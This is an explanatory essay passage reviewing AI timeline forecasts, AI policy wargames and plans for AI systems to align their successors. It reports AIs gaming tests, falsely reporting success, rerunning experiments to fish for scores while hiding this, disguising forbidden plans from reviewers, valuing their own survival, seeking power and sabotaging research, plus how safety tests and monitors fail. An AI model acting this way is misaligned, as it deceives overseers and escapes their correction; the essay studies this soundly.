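When the scenario appeared, its authors' medians for a superhuman coder ranged from 2028 to 2030. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and later moved to 2030. Lifland's moved to about 2035, though he still gave a substantial chance to much earlier dates. The interview appeared in August 2026, but these figures predate the group's spring forecast.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of their scenario's pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that rate, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid 2029. A note in July raised the figure to about 75 percent. Karnofsky had hoped for this kind of check when he proposed that people repeat a nearcast every year or so, and it was possible here because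 the scenario contained so many numbers.

The forecasts had already begun to shorten again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder more than a year earlier. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knew what horizon corresponded to full automation. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, and also used AI companies' revenue. Their dates moved only slightly earlier.

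The large change in the forecasts came on 10 November 2026, after METR estimated that the speed of Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the speedup to AI and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. In the scenario, OpenBrain has one in August 2027.

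This reversed the postponement that Marcus had announced. Less than three months earlier, the team's model had given the new figure a chance of under 4 percent, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. When the team kept only the model runs that matched METR's estimate, the median date was February 2027, while simpler extrapolations ranged from July 2027 to mid 2028. All of these results depend heavily on one estimate for one company, and the team published quickly and warned of possible errors. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) found many sceptics among those who responded.

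The group had also begun to give the advice it left out in 2025. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, which, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. In November Lifland and his colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Paul Christiano, whom Karnofsky had credited with much of his advice to Magma, also wanted a pause. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano thought AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months.

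## Tabletop exercises and wargames

In a tabletop exercise, or wargame, different people play the companies, the governments and sometimes the AIs, and each decides turn by turn how to respond to the others, whereas in a scenario written by one team, the same few people decide what every actor does. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 such exercises while writing *AI 2027*, and their group kept running them afterwards. Researchers at Cambridge had started a separate series earlier, and RAND has built a large one around decisions that American officials might face.

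### How an exercise works

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler described a game led by a facilitator from the AI 2027 team. A dozen people took part. One played the American president, another the president's chief of staff, and a third represented everyone who works on AI safety. Adler played the AI. Each 30-minute round stood for a few months, and the AI became more capable each round at the pace forecast in AI 2027.

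Adler began by rolling dice to determine his AI's values. The resulting AI would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity, though it was not evil. A group that plays repeatedly can get an AI with different goals each time, while the written scenario had to settle on one set.

In the AI Futures Project's games, a game master decides whether each action succeeds and has little time to think. One player, who had spent more than six hours in a game, wished for accurate responses to inventive strategies instead of quick improvised rulings. Adler pointed out that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's. Unless the game master compensates for this, the later rounds will understate what the AI could do.

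Organisers differ in how much they record. RAND assigns a notetaker to each session and later compares notes from several groups. *Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI*, a post about a tool for automating such games, describes another series whose organisers, for simplicity, tracked only the best AI inside each project and any rogue AIs. They kept no systematic record of computing power or of which models companies had released, so it would be hard to tell afterwards why one project had pulled ahead.

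### Intelligence Rising

The longest-running of the main series is Intelligence Rising. According to *Intelligence Rising*, a page by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the project had no name until Shahar Avin received a seed grant. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University designed it to let decision-makers test their assumptions about how AI might develop. It now has five versions, including an online role-play and an educational board game. Typically, four teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and companies that develop AI.

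Jack Clark (2024) reported in *Import AI 388* that the researchers had overseen 43 games across four years by October 2024. The games therefore began in 2020 at the latest, about two years before Karnofsky wrote about nearcasting. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues based their analysis on the experiences of the games' facilitators.

In most games the companies ended up racing. Players who ran companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) also reported that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The designers had become more worried about this over time. They also found that misinformation and bias cause problems well before AI becomes very powerful, and that games can unfold in very different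 ways.

The finding about force complicates Karnofsky's last resort, in which Magma urges governments to suppress dangerous projects elsewhere. In Intelligence Rising, the leader can also be attacked because its lead is so large. A company that delays deployment to make its AI safer gives frightened governments more time to attack, unless it can convince them that the delay is real.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the main lesson was that coordination is hard. But by his own description, players start out as developers competing to build and deploy AGI, so some of the competition comes from the rules. The people who analysed the games had also developed them. The games' results are good evidence that players easily fall into a race from this starting point, but weaker evidence that real companies would, since they have customers, lawyers and staff who may object.

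### The AI Futures Project's later games

The AI Futures Project has also varied the starting conditions. In a variant similar to its "Plan A", the American executive is more competent and much more worried about AI than the designers expect, and leads an international agreement to pause for as long as possible. In another, "Optimal China", the Chinese government is the worried and competent one, and everyone else behaves as expected. Someone who played both reported that the humans easily won the first and the AIs easily won the second.

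China had little to bargain with because America had more computing power and more influence abroad. It could not persuade even Brazil to support its proposal. The game also started only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time to build support. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly, and he wanted to try again. A single game can't show whether the position was hopeless or the players missed a better strategy.

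The China game also produced two complications that a writer might have missed. First, missile strikes destroyed many of the world's data centres, which made Taiwan, the largest source of new AI chips, even more important. If strikes destroy three-quarters of existing computing power, for example, each month of Taiwan's production becomes four times as large a share of what remains. Second, the companies' safety tests failed because they were designed to detect flagrant misbehaviour, while the AI sought power within certain ethical limits and would never have done the things the companies tested for.

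The same player noticed that AIs in these games gain control through persuasion before they are superhuman, since everyone important relies on AI advisers. The player was not sure that real AIs would be so persuasive. The game can't test this, because the people at the table decide how persuasive the AI is.

### A RAND exercise, turn by turn

According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, RAND has run hundreds of these exercises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, beginning in spring 2025. RAND designs each two-hour session for 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. The players act as members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. The facilitator plays the national security adviser.

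1. An expert briefs the players on a huge cyberattack. It has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.
2. The players question the expert and discuss what to recommend. If China launched the attack, they regard it as an act of war and want to discourage a move against Taiwan. If terrorists did it, they want a broad coalition that includes China. If an AI is acting on its own, they need China's help at once to lock down networks. They can't prepare to confront China and seek its close cooperation at the same time, so they look for steps that make sense whoever is responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres.
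3. One week passes in the game. The expert confirms that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and taken over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows what they want.
4. The players recommend new measures. In all four runs they wanted to cooperate with China and strike back at the AI, with options that ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted backups from which to restore essential services. One group realised that the AI had probably compromised the communications they would need to organise any of this.
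5. The facilitator asks the players to reconsider their first decisions. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done beforehand.

The players asked for ways to trace an attack quickly and to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared this would wreck equipment the country needed.

Players in RAND's exercise discuss China, but no one plays it, and the crisis takes the same turn whatever they recommend. The exercise therefore tests how officials reason when they lack information and time, but provides little evidence of how a rival would respond. Smith and his colleagues planned to repeat the scenario with extra help for the players, such as the ability to trace the attack. Comparing those groups with the first four would show whether the help changes their advice, but not whether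 the advice would work.

### The same choice on paper

The RAND players faced a version of Magma's choice between action risk and inaction risk. In every run, some of them argued that defence against AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI, and wanted plans for developing it quickly during the crisis. The RAND report does not explain how they would make sure that the new AI was safer than the one attacking them. Karnofsky wrote out his reasoning, so Siegmann and Lifland could identify the step they doubted and calculate what followed if it was wrong. The combined opinions of a dozen people after a two-hour meeting are much harder to challenge in this way.

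The RAND exercise exposed Karnofsky's assumption that Magma and its partner agency trusted each other. The players did not know who their enemy was, and the best response to one suspect ruled out the best response to another. Someone who writes a plan alone knows who can be trusted, and can easily forget that the people in the story don't.

A developer's choice to delay shows the difference between nearcasts and games even more clearly. Suppose Magma is 12 months ahead and announces that it will spend the time on safety. If its closest rival responds by working 50% faster, Magma has only eight months. A nearcast can include this reaction if its author thinks of it, but in a game like Intelligence Rising, the rival's player has a reason to think of it. However, a game can't hold everything else constant, so if the next group of players delays and fares better, the delay may not be the reason.

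### What the games can teach

RAND argues for exercises because it expects governments to make much of their AI policy in response to crises, since nobody can foresee the technology's effects well enough to legislate in advance. Rehearsing a crisis can reveal which information and plans would be missing. Girven, who works on RAND's games, argued that they bring structured feedback into a field that is still mostly speculative. Karnofsky had also hoped that repeating a nearcast would provide a feedback loop. In both cases the feedback comes from people's judgement, so it can reveal a gap in a plan more reliably than it can confirm that the plan would succeed.

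There is some evidence that players learn. Adler wrote that the experience changed how he thought about AI risk, and the player who spent more than six hours in one game felt that a similar exercise of an hour and a half had taught about as much. These are impressions, though, and vivid experiences can also mislead people. A better test would be to ask players for forecasts before and after a game and compare both with what happened later.

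RAND's results clearly reflect the designers' choices. The Robot Insurgency players, who faced a cyberattack, asked for faster analysis of cyberattacks. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reported proposals for better biological surveillance and early warning. Both sets of proposals may be sensible, but neither shows which danger deserves more money. In Robot Insurgency, the designers deliberately emphasised loss of control over AI, and once they told the players that a rogue AI had spread worldwide, the players had an obvious reason to want cooperation with China.

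The four Robot Insurgency groups had 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts at RAND or elsewhere. One group of 12 had a single official and nine junior analysts. RAND wanted a range of backgrounds because the effects of AGI are uncertain. That mix is reasonable for collecting ideas, but it is a weak basis for predicting what a real committee would do. Even agreement among all four groups proves little, because if only 47 percent of possible groups would make a certain recommendation, four random groups would still all make it about one time in 20.

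Other series have similar problems. *Scaling Wargaming* describes games that had no experts to play the Chinese government and sometimes none for the American government or the technical roles. Players overlooked important options, and changing the starting situation took a lot of effort.

The post proposes using AI to do more of the work of running games. Its tool, grim, takes a player's action, uses a language model to list possible outcomes with a weight for each, and picks one at random. Another model turns the result into a story. The developers hoped this would allow 5 to 100 times as many serious games. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) goes further and has AI models play nuclear crises against each other, which could produce thousands of games. It found that a scenario's framing affects how the models behave, and it argues that the method's value depends on learning where models do and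 don't reason like people. If the models all share a mistaken idea of how China's leaders think, every game will repeat that mistake.

Writing a scenario can provide some of the discipline of a wargame without any players. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they improve the outcome. Lifland had found this when his team could not write a realistic ending with a long delay. But the writers invent everyone's reactions, so a proposal that works on paper may still fail against a determined opponent.

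### How far the games descend from the nearcasts

Intelligence Rising predates the nearcasts, and there is no documented evidence that they changed it later. RAND's games are closer in form to the nearcasts. They are set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that technology and world politics have changed little except as specified in the scenario, which is close to Karnofsky's premise.

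Even so, Smith and his colleagues credit the "Day After" method, which RAND researchers had developed and a 2003 RAND book described. They do not cite Karnofsky. RAND lists Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky helped run in 2022, among the donors that helped pay for the work. RAND says donors have no influence on its findings, and the funding is not evidence that Open Philanthropy supplied the idea.

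Some calls for AI wargames came from outside AI. *It is time to start war gaming for AGI* was inspired by five exercises, with 175 participants, about an authoritarian candidate winning the American presidency.

The AI Futures Project has the most plausible connection to the nearcasts, because Kokotajlo and Lifland had both responded to Karnofsky's plans, but they may not have drawn on those plans for their games. The influence of their own game is easier to trace. The organisers of the *AGI Animals Wargame* ran the AI 2027 exercise once unchanged to learn how it worked, then rewrote it around animal welfare. They chose players for their potential influence on the animal movement. The players took the roles of governments, AI companies, meat producers and campaigners, and negotiated over four rounds in three hours.

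## Using early AI systems to align their successors

Karnofsky's 2022 list of uses for safe AI included research into making stronger AI safe, and almost every company plan since then has relied on that use. In these plans, the first very capable AI helps people align the next one, which then helps align its own successor. At some point people let the AIs run the research and make the related decisions, which planners call the handoff.

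### Where the idea came from

The plan is older than the nearcasts. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, proposed it in March 2022 in *A minimal viable product for alignment*, five months before Karnofsky's advice to Magma. In business, a minimal viable product is the simplest version that customers will use. Leike wanted the equivalent for alignment, an AI aligned just well enough to speed up alignment research on more capable systems. He thought this would be easier than solving the whole problem, because such an AI wouldn't need access to the open internet or abilities beyond those of the best human experts.

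OpenAI adopted the idea on 24 August 2022, the day before Karnofsky introduced nearcasting. In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote that the company would train AI with human feedback, then train AI to help people evaluate other AI, and finally train AI to do alignment research. Human researchers would gradually move from producing research to reviewing it. Karnofsky published his list five days after OpenAI's post, so it cannot have inspired either text.

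A simpler explanation for the resemblance is that both plans drew on Paul Christiano's earlier proposal for "amplification", which builds a strong and trustworthy system out of many copies of a weaker one. OpenAI named it among the techniques it wanted to use. Karnofsky, who credited his conversations with Christiano, included a version of it among the ways Magma could give accurate rewards. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already criticized the proposal in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. Christiano replied there that the difficulties were real, but that he did not see why they should be about as hard as solving alignment from scratch.

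Later writers mostly credit Leike with the idea. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) takes the term "alignment MVP" from him. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute, names Leike, Carlsmith and Clymer as inspirations for the version it analyses. Clymer had reused the name Magma from the nearcasts, which links them weakly to that paper but does not show that the idea reached it this way. Karnofsky's contribution was to place the idea in a company with a deadline, where alignment research competed with other uses of the same AI.

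### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team to carry out this plan, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. Its goal was to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) explains that they meant to build a trustworthy, roughly human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem. They would train it with help from other AIs on tasks that people find hard to judge, search automatically for bad behaviour, and then stress-test the whole process.

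OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, in 2023. That amount would be only 5 percent of the total once the supply had grown fourfold.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, less than a year into the team's four-year plan, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He went to Anthropic, where he continued the same line of research. The team ended long before it could have built its automated researcher, so its closure is little evidence about whether the method works, but it does show that a company's promise to reserve resources for alignment can be weak.

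### How one round works

Bowkis and colleagues model AI development as a series of agents, each more capable than the last.

1. People and many copies of the current AI, Agent N, look for ways to align its successor, Agent N+1.
2. They combine the results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, given all the evidence.
3. If the estimate is good enough, the company deploys Agent N+1, which joins the workforce that studies Agent N+2.
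4. The AIs do a larger share of the work in each round. Once they outperform people at every relevant task, they take over primary responsibility for the research.

The series must begin with an Agent 0 that is not scheming. Each step must also be small enough that Agent N can do the research needed to align Agent N+1, which is the gradual progress Karnofsky's optimists hoped for.

In the early rounds, the AIs improve models on measures of alignment, build test environments and watch other models for misbehaviour. People choose the measures and write the assessment. Later, the AIs propose new lines of research and write the assessments, perhaps using concepts that people don't know. Human researchers then mainly review the results, as a funding body does with its grants.

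In that later period, the assessment must estimate both whether Agent N+1 is scheming and, because it will do research too, whether people will be able to judge its work well enough to assess Agent N+2.

### Whether people can check the work

OpenAI's plan assumed that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it". Leike told 80,000 Hours that this was one of his reasons for optimism. He had some evidence that AI assistance helps people evaluate work. People who were given a model's critical comments on a summary found 50 percent more flaws on average, even when someone had written the summary to be plausible but wrong.

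Commenters on Leike's post disputed the assumption from the start. One argued that selecting research because reviewers like it will also select research that fools them. Another gave the example that if 2²⁰⁰ possible documents would look to a reviewer like promising alignment proposals, and 2¹⁰⁰ of them would work, then a document an AI picks only for looking promising has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of working.

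A defender of the plan replied that the same arithmetic applies to human researchers, whose proposals also have to look good, yet some of their work is sound. The critic answered that people can examine their own reasoning and show it to others, whereas an AI might find it easier to fake humanlike reasoning than to follow it. Neither could say how often a real AI would produce persuasive but unsound proposals.

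They also disagreed about which subjects alignment resembles. In mathematics, people can recognise a proof that they could never have found. One sceptic thought alignment was more like philosophy, and pointed out that even in cryptography people had spent far more effort learning to recognise a good cipher than designing any particular one. Leike doubted that people could reliably reject every bad proposal unaided, and relied on the weaker claim that people with AI assistance can judge proposals more easily than they can produce them.

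Bowkis and colleagues make the best-developed sceptical case, which applies even if none of the AIs is scheming. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones with no clear standard of success. Alignment research contains many fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Researchers cannot safely give a powerful AI a real chance to do harm, so they study substitutes such as honesty tests and must then judge how much they can learn about the danger from the results.

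Combining evidence from several studies is another such task. Suppose researchers start with even odds that a model is scheming, and ten studies each give a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to 1 in 1,025. If all ten depend on the same mistaken assumption about how scheming would show itself, they count as at most one study, and the chance is still at least 1 in 3. The combined estimate could therefore be badly wrong even if each study is correct within its stated uncertainty.

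Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AIs' mistakes to be harder to catch. Training for human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AIs also make errors no person would think to look for, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Copies of one model share blind spots, and they may produce more research than anyone can cross-check. Some solutions may rest on arguments that people cannot follow.

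Current models already cheat or overstate their results, especially on hard tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29 percent of the time. Most such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

Scientists in other fields correct bad judgement by repeated trial. Physicists gave up the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, after experiments and a better theory counted against it. In alignment, researchers may not discover that an assessment was wrong until they have deployed a misaligned AI.

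Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. Developers could train AIs on research that people can check and hope the training carries over to research they can't. Or they could break hard judgements into easier pieces, as Karnofsky suggested for Magma. Neither is ready, and existing methods such as debate between AIs don't solve the problem of correlated evidence. In 2022, one defender of Leike's plan had partly answered the objection that people can't recognise good alignment research. If they can't, they will also have trouble acting on good human proposals, so the objection weakens every plan for aligning powerful AI, though a slower, human-led effort would have more time to find its errors.

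### What automated researchers could do in 2026

Several experiments have now tested parts of the plan, and the results depend heavily on whether the task came with a score.

In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, with Leike among the authors, AI agents worked on a small model of the whole problem. A weak language model, which stands for human supervisors, labels training examples for a stronger one. The aim is to get the strong model to perform as well as if it had learned from correct labels. The score is the fraction of the gap that a method closes:

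(student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, which shared their findings and code, reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems that the agents had not used. But when the researchers tried one of the other successful methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. Some worked out the correct answer to a test question by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Because the agents could submit as often as they liked, the 0.97 probably overstates their performance.

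*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) came closer to real alignment work. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train small open models out of ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. Five agents worked in parallel on each kind for up to 48 hours. They could see their scores on several tests but not the questions, and the researchers kept one further test hidden from them. Models trained with the best-scoring methods did better than the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten kinds of misbehaviour, and these methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

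For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research had up to eight hours each to propose methods. The agents' best method did better on all seven failures the people tackled, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get there. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help.

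Chen and colleagues then tried something close to one round of the plan. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received only part of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one brought the model to 65 percent on an audit covering all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72 percent.

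This is the most encouraging evidence for the plan so far, but it concerns known failures that have tests. Such tests cannot find a kind of misalignment that nobody has thought to measure. The gap between helper and successor was also tiny. The gains may have come with worse instruction following. In the small-model experiments, the models' ability to follow precise instructions fell in all ten cases, by amounts that the researchers' check was too coarse to reject. Another version of the study is titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which describes the result better.

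Agents did much worse when they had to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished conference papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, chips for experiments and internet access. The original papers' authors graded the agents' papers from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

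The agents handled all the engineering, although nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected them to get stuck in errors. But the agents lacked judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. They dropped their most ambitious ideas after tests on tiny datasets, then presented the weak negative results as findings. When AI reviewers rejected their drafts, they added caveats instead of rethinking the work. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

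The study bears directly on whether AIs can help people check research. The AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts found, but buried the serious ones among minor complaints. The study covered only two papers, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's writing. Both papers were bad, so the results don't show whether the reviewers can recognise good research or simply reject everything.

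In October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported a test that had a clear score and required invention. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet. Epoch AI compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15 percent of that method's gain after adjusting for its slower training, and Fable 5 made no real improvement.

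Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, and their reports hid or barely mentioned this. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that had apparently memorised the human method did better but still fell short of it, so the difficulty lay in carrying out ideas as well as in coming up with them. The misleading reports may matter more for the alignment plan than the low scores, because a person would have to check every result before relying on it.

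These findings may date quickly. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that METR's time horizon, at a 50 percent success rate, rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried those two models and four others on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

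### Whether the helper can be trusted

Using early AI systems to align their successors assumes that those systems are trying to help. Yudkowsky has long doubted this. His view, as a commenter on Leike's post summarised it, is that any AI smart enough to help with alignment will also be smart enough that it is inevitably trying to kill people. Mowshowitz objected to the Superalignment plan in 2023 on related grounds. He argued that an AI that matches people at alignment research would also match them at research on making AI more powerful, so the helper would already be the dangerous system.

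OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that this might be true, and that if so, it would get little help from its own systems. But it expected an AI with human-level skill in a few relevant fields to be easier to align than a general one. The commenter who summarised Yudkowsky's view traced it partly to a belief that AI will begin improving itself explosively before it becomes highly competent at other research. The commenter thought this belief was probably mistaken, but gave only even odds that useful alignment work would arrive before self-improvement became critical. Someone else guessed that people would get 5 to 10 years or more of useful work from AIs that were not yet deceptive.

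The experiments of 2026 count somewhat against the strongest form of Yudkowsky's claim, since agents did useful work on some alignment problems without any sign of trying to seize control. They also count against easy optimism, since Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in eight of those the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from its reviewer. None of the cheating made it into the reported results, but Chen and colleagues noted that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

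A misaligned helper could cause harm just by doing slightly worse research than it is capable of, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, or by leaving a flaw in its successor's training. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that sabotage and hidden abilities were worth addressing soon, because the first models able to automate much of AI research would also take on the first important alignment projects with little supervision. Hobbhahn and Shlegeris propose monitoring and control, so that the company gets useful work even from an AI it doesn't trust. This works best where people can verify the work, so it offers the least protection on fuzzy tasks.

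### Who gets the extra labour

When Leike proposed the plan, he also conceded that a system that speeds up experimental alignment research would probably speed up machine-learning research too, because most of the alignment work is ordinary machine-learning research. He argued that companies would automate machine learning anyway, so building an alignment helper might not change the overall pace. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* called this response confusing.

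Even if Leike's answer is correct, a company could end up worse off, because safety depends on which kind of research speeds up more. Suppose the company needs three years to align a dangerous system that is five years away, which leaves two years to spare. If AI then makes alignment research three times as fast and all other AI research ten times as fast, the alignment work takes one year, but the dangerous system arrives in six months.

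AI may speed up capability research more than alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues point out that capability is easy to measure, so developers can try a change, see the score and try again. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to be harder to study, since serious failures may appear only when an AI works independently for days, and studying them would take many long and expensive runs. Companies also have a commercial reason to favour capability. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* argues that whoever automates AI research first could gain a decisive advantage, which gives every company a motive to take people out of the process.

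Planners can only answer this by deciding in advance who gets the AI's labour. OpenAI tried to do so with its 20 percent compute pledge but did not follow through. Clymer wanted Magma to move its resources towards safety once research had sped up, and Karnofsky's Magma could spend its lead on alignment work, but Magma is a hypothetical company, so both writers could assume it would do these things.

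### What a handoff requires

The plans differ most over when people should stop checking the AIs' work. In Bowman's second chapter, AIs do the research while people can still roughly follow it, and people make the main decisions. Clymer would let human researchers retire once AIs were at least as trustworthy and capable as them.

Greenblatt wanted something more specific, AIs that people could defer to even on important questions where nobody could check the answer. They would have to outcompete top human experts, but he would prefer them to be notably less smart than those experts and to make up the difference with speed and knowledge. He thought ruling out serious misalignment would be the hardest part, but that the AIs would also need good philosophical judgement and would have to try hard even when nobody could tell whether they had. His condition is the most demanding of the three, and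 the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AIs' judgement of this kind lags well behind their engineering.

Carlsmith stops short of proposing a handoff to AIs. He hopes that they can first automate the research that is easier to evaluate, and that this will help people safely automate the more conceptual research. A commenter objected that if the process still needs people, they will limit how quickly a company can turn computing power into alignment research. Carlsmith's essay relies on speed because there may be little time to do the work. A company therefore has to accept either a slower process that includes people or a faster one that it must trust.

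The companies' own targets mostly concern AI research in general. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis thought one was a few years away. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reported that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. According to the forecasting site FutureSearch, Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists its two thresholds for automated AI research as not reached. FutureSearch put the chance of a crossing before the end of 2027 at about 31 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic declared that its own threshold had been met, partly because of what it expected from later models.

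None of these thresholds requires the AI to be good at the parts of alignment research that are hard to check. Epoch AI has tried a finer measure, rating from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each of more than sixty AI research tasks. A company that rated its alignment work this way, and recorded which results its staff could verify, would have a better basis for deciding what to hand over to AI.

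## Government actors: from an imagined agency to a US–China agreement

When a company alone judges whether its AI is ready to take over research, no outsider can overrule it. Karnofsky's 2022 deployment plan gave some of that power to an outside body, the International AI Agency (IAIA), named after the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites. Most company plans of 2024 and 2025 left out such a body, but other planners kept asking who could restrain a careless developer. By 2026 the most detailed answer was an agreement between the American and Chinese governments.

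### What IAIA would do

Karnofsky left IAIA's legal form open. It might be a private nonprofit that monitors AI companies with their permission, or a treaty body that can shut projects down. Either way, he expected it to rely mainly on informal legitimacy. IAIA would attract leading experts and argue its case so well that governments would normally follow its recommendations. Formal powers could speed this up, for example if Congress authorised the president in advance to act on IAIA's advice.

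IAIA's tasks change over the three phases of Magma's story.

- Before Magma has safe transformative AI, IAIA tracks major projects, estimates how close each one is to being dangerous, and examines its safety work. It can criticise careless companies, and endorse careful ones so that they find it easier to hire staff or obtain computing power. It also passes on safety methods and helps rivals make deals.
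- Once Magma has such AI, IAIA uses it to detect and stop dangerous projects. It might require other developers' systems to do as well in alignment tests as if they had used the best techniques known.
- When misaligned AI is no longer a serious threat, IAIA might help governments reach a compromise, so that none of them uses AI to dominate the rest.

Under Karnofsky's drastic measures, the imagined agency IAIA would urge governments to suppress dangerous AI, by force if necessary. Governments had already suppressed other dangerous technologies, such as biological weapons and ozone-damaging chemicals. He wanted people who already had good relationships with officials to make the request, because a frightened government might instead rush to deploy its own AI first. In footnotes, he speculated that chips could have features that let outsiders monitor their use or switch them off.

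He thought that work towards something like IAIA should arguably have started by 2022, but that it was too early to push for an actual regulator. People first needed ways to monitor AI projects worldwide and judge how dangerous a system was, as well as experience in combining confidential information from several companies. This order is sensible but slow. An agency that depends on its reputation may need many years to earn one, and Magma's lead lasts two years at most.

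### Other answers, 2023 to 2025

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an institution with far more power than IAIA. MAGIC would be the only body allowed to build advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else, let developers keep making narrower systems, and share the benefits of MAGIC's research. If the ban held, nobody would have to deploy a risky AI for fear of a less careful rival. But Hausenloy and colleagues did not address whether governments would agree to the ban or what specific rules would enforce it. This is the proposal's main weakness, because the rest of it depends on the ban.

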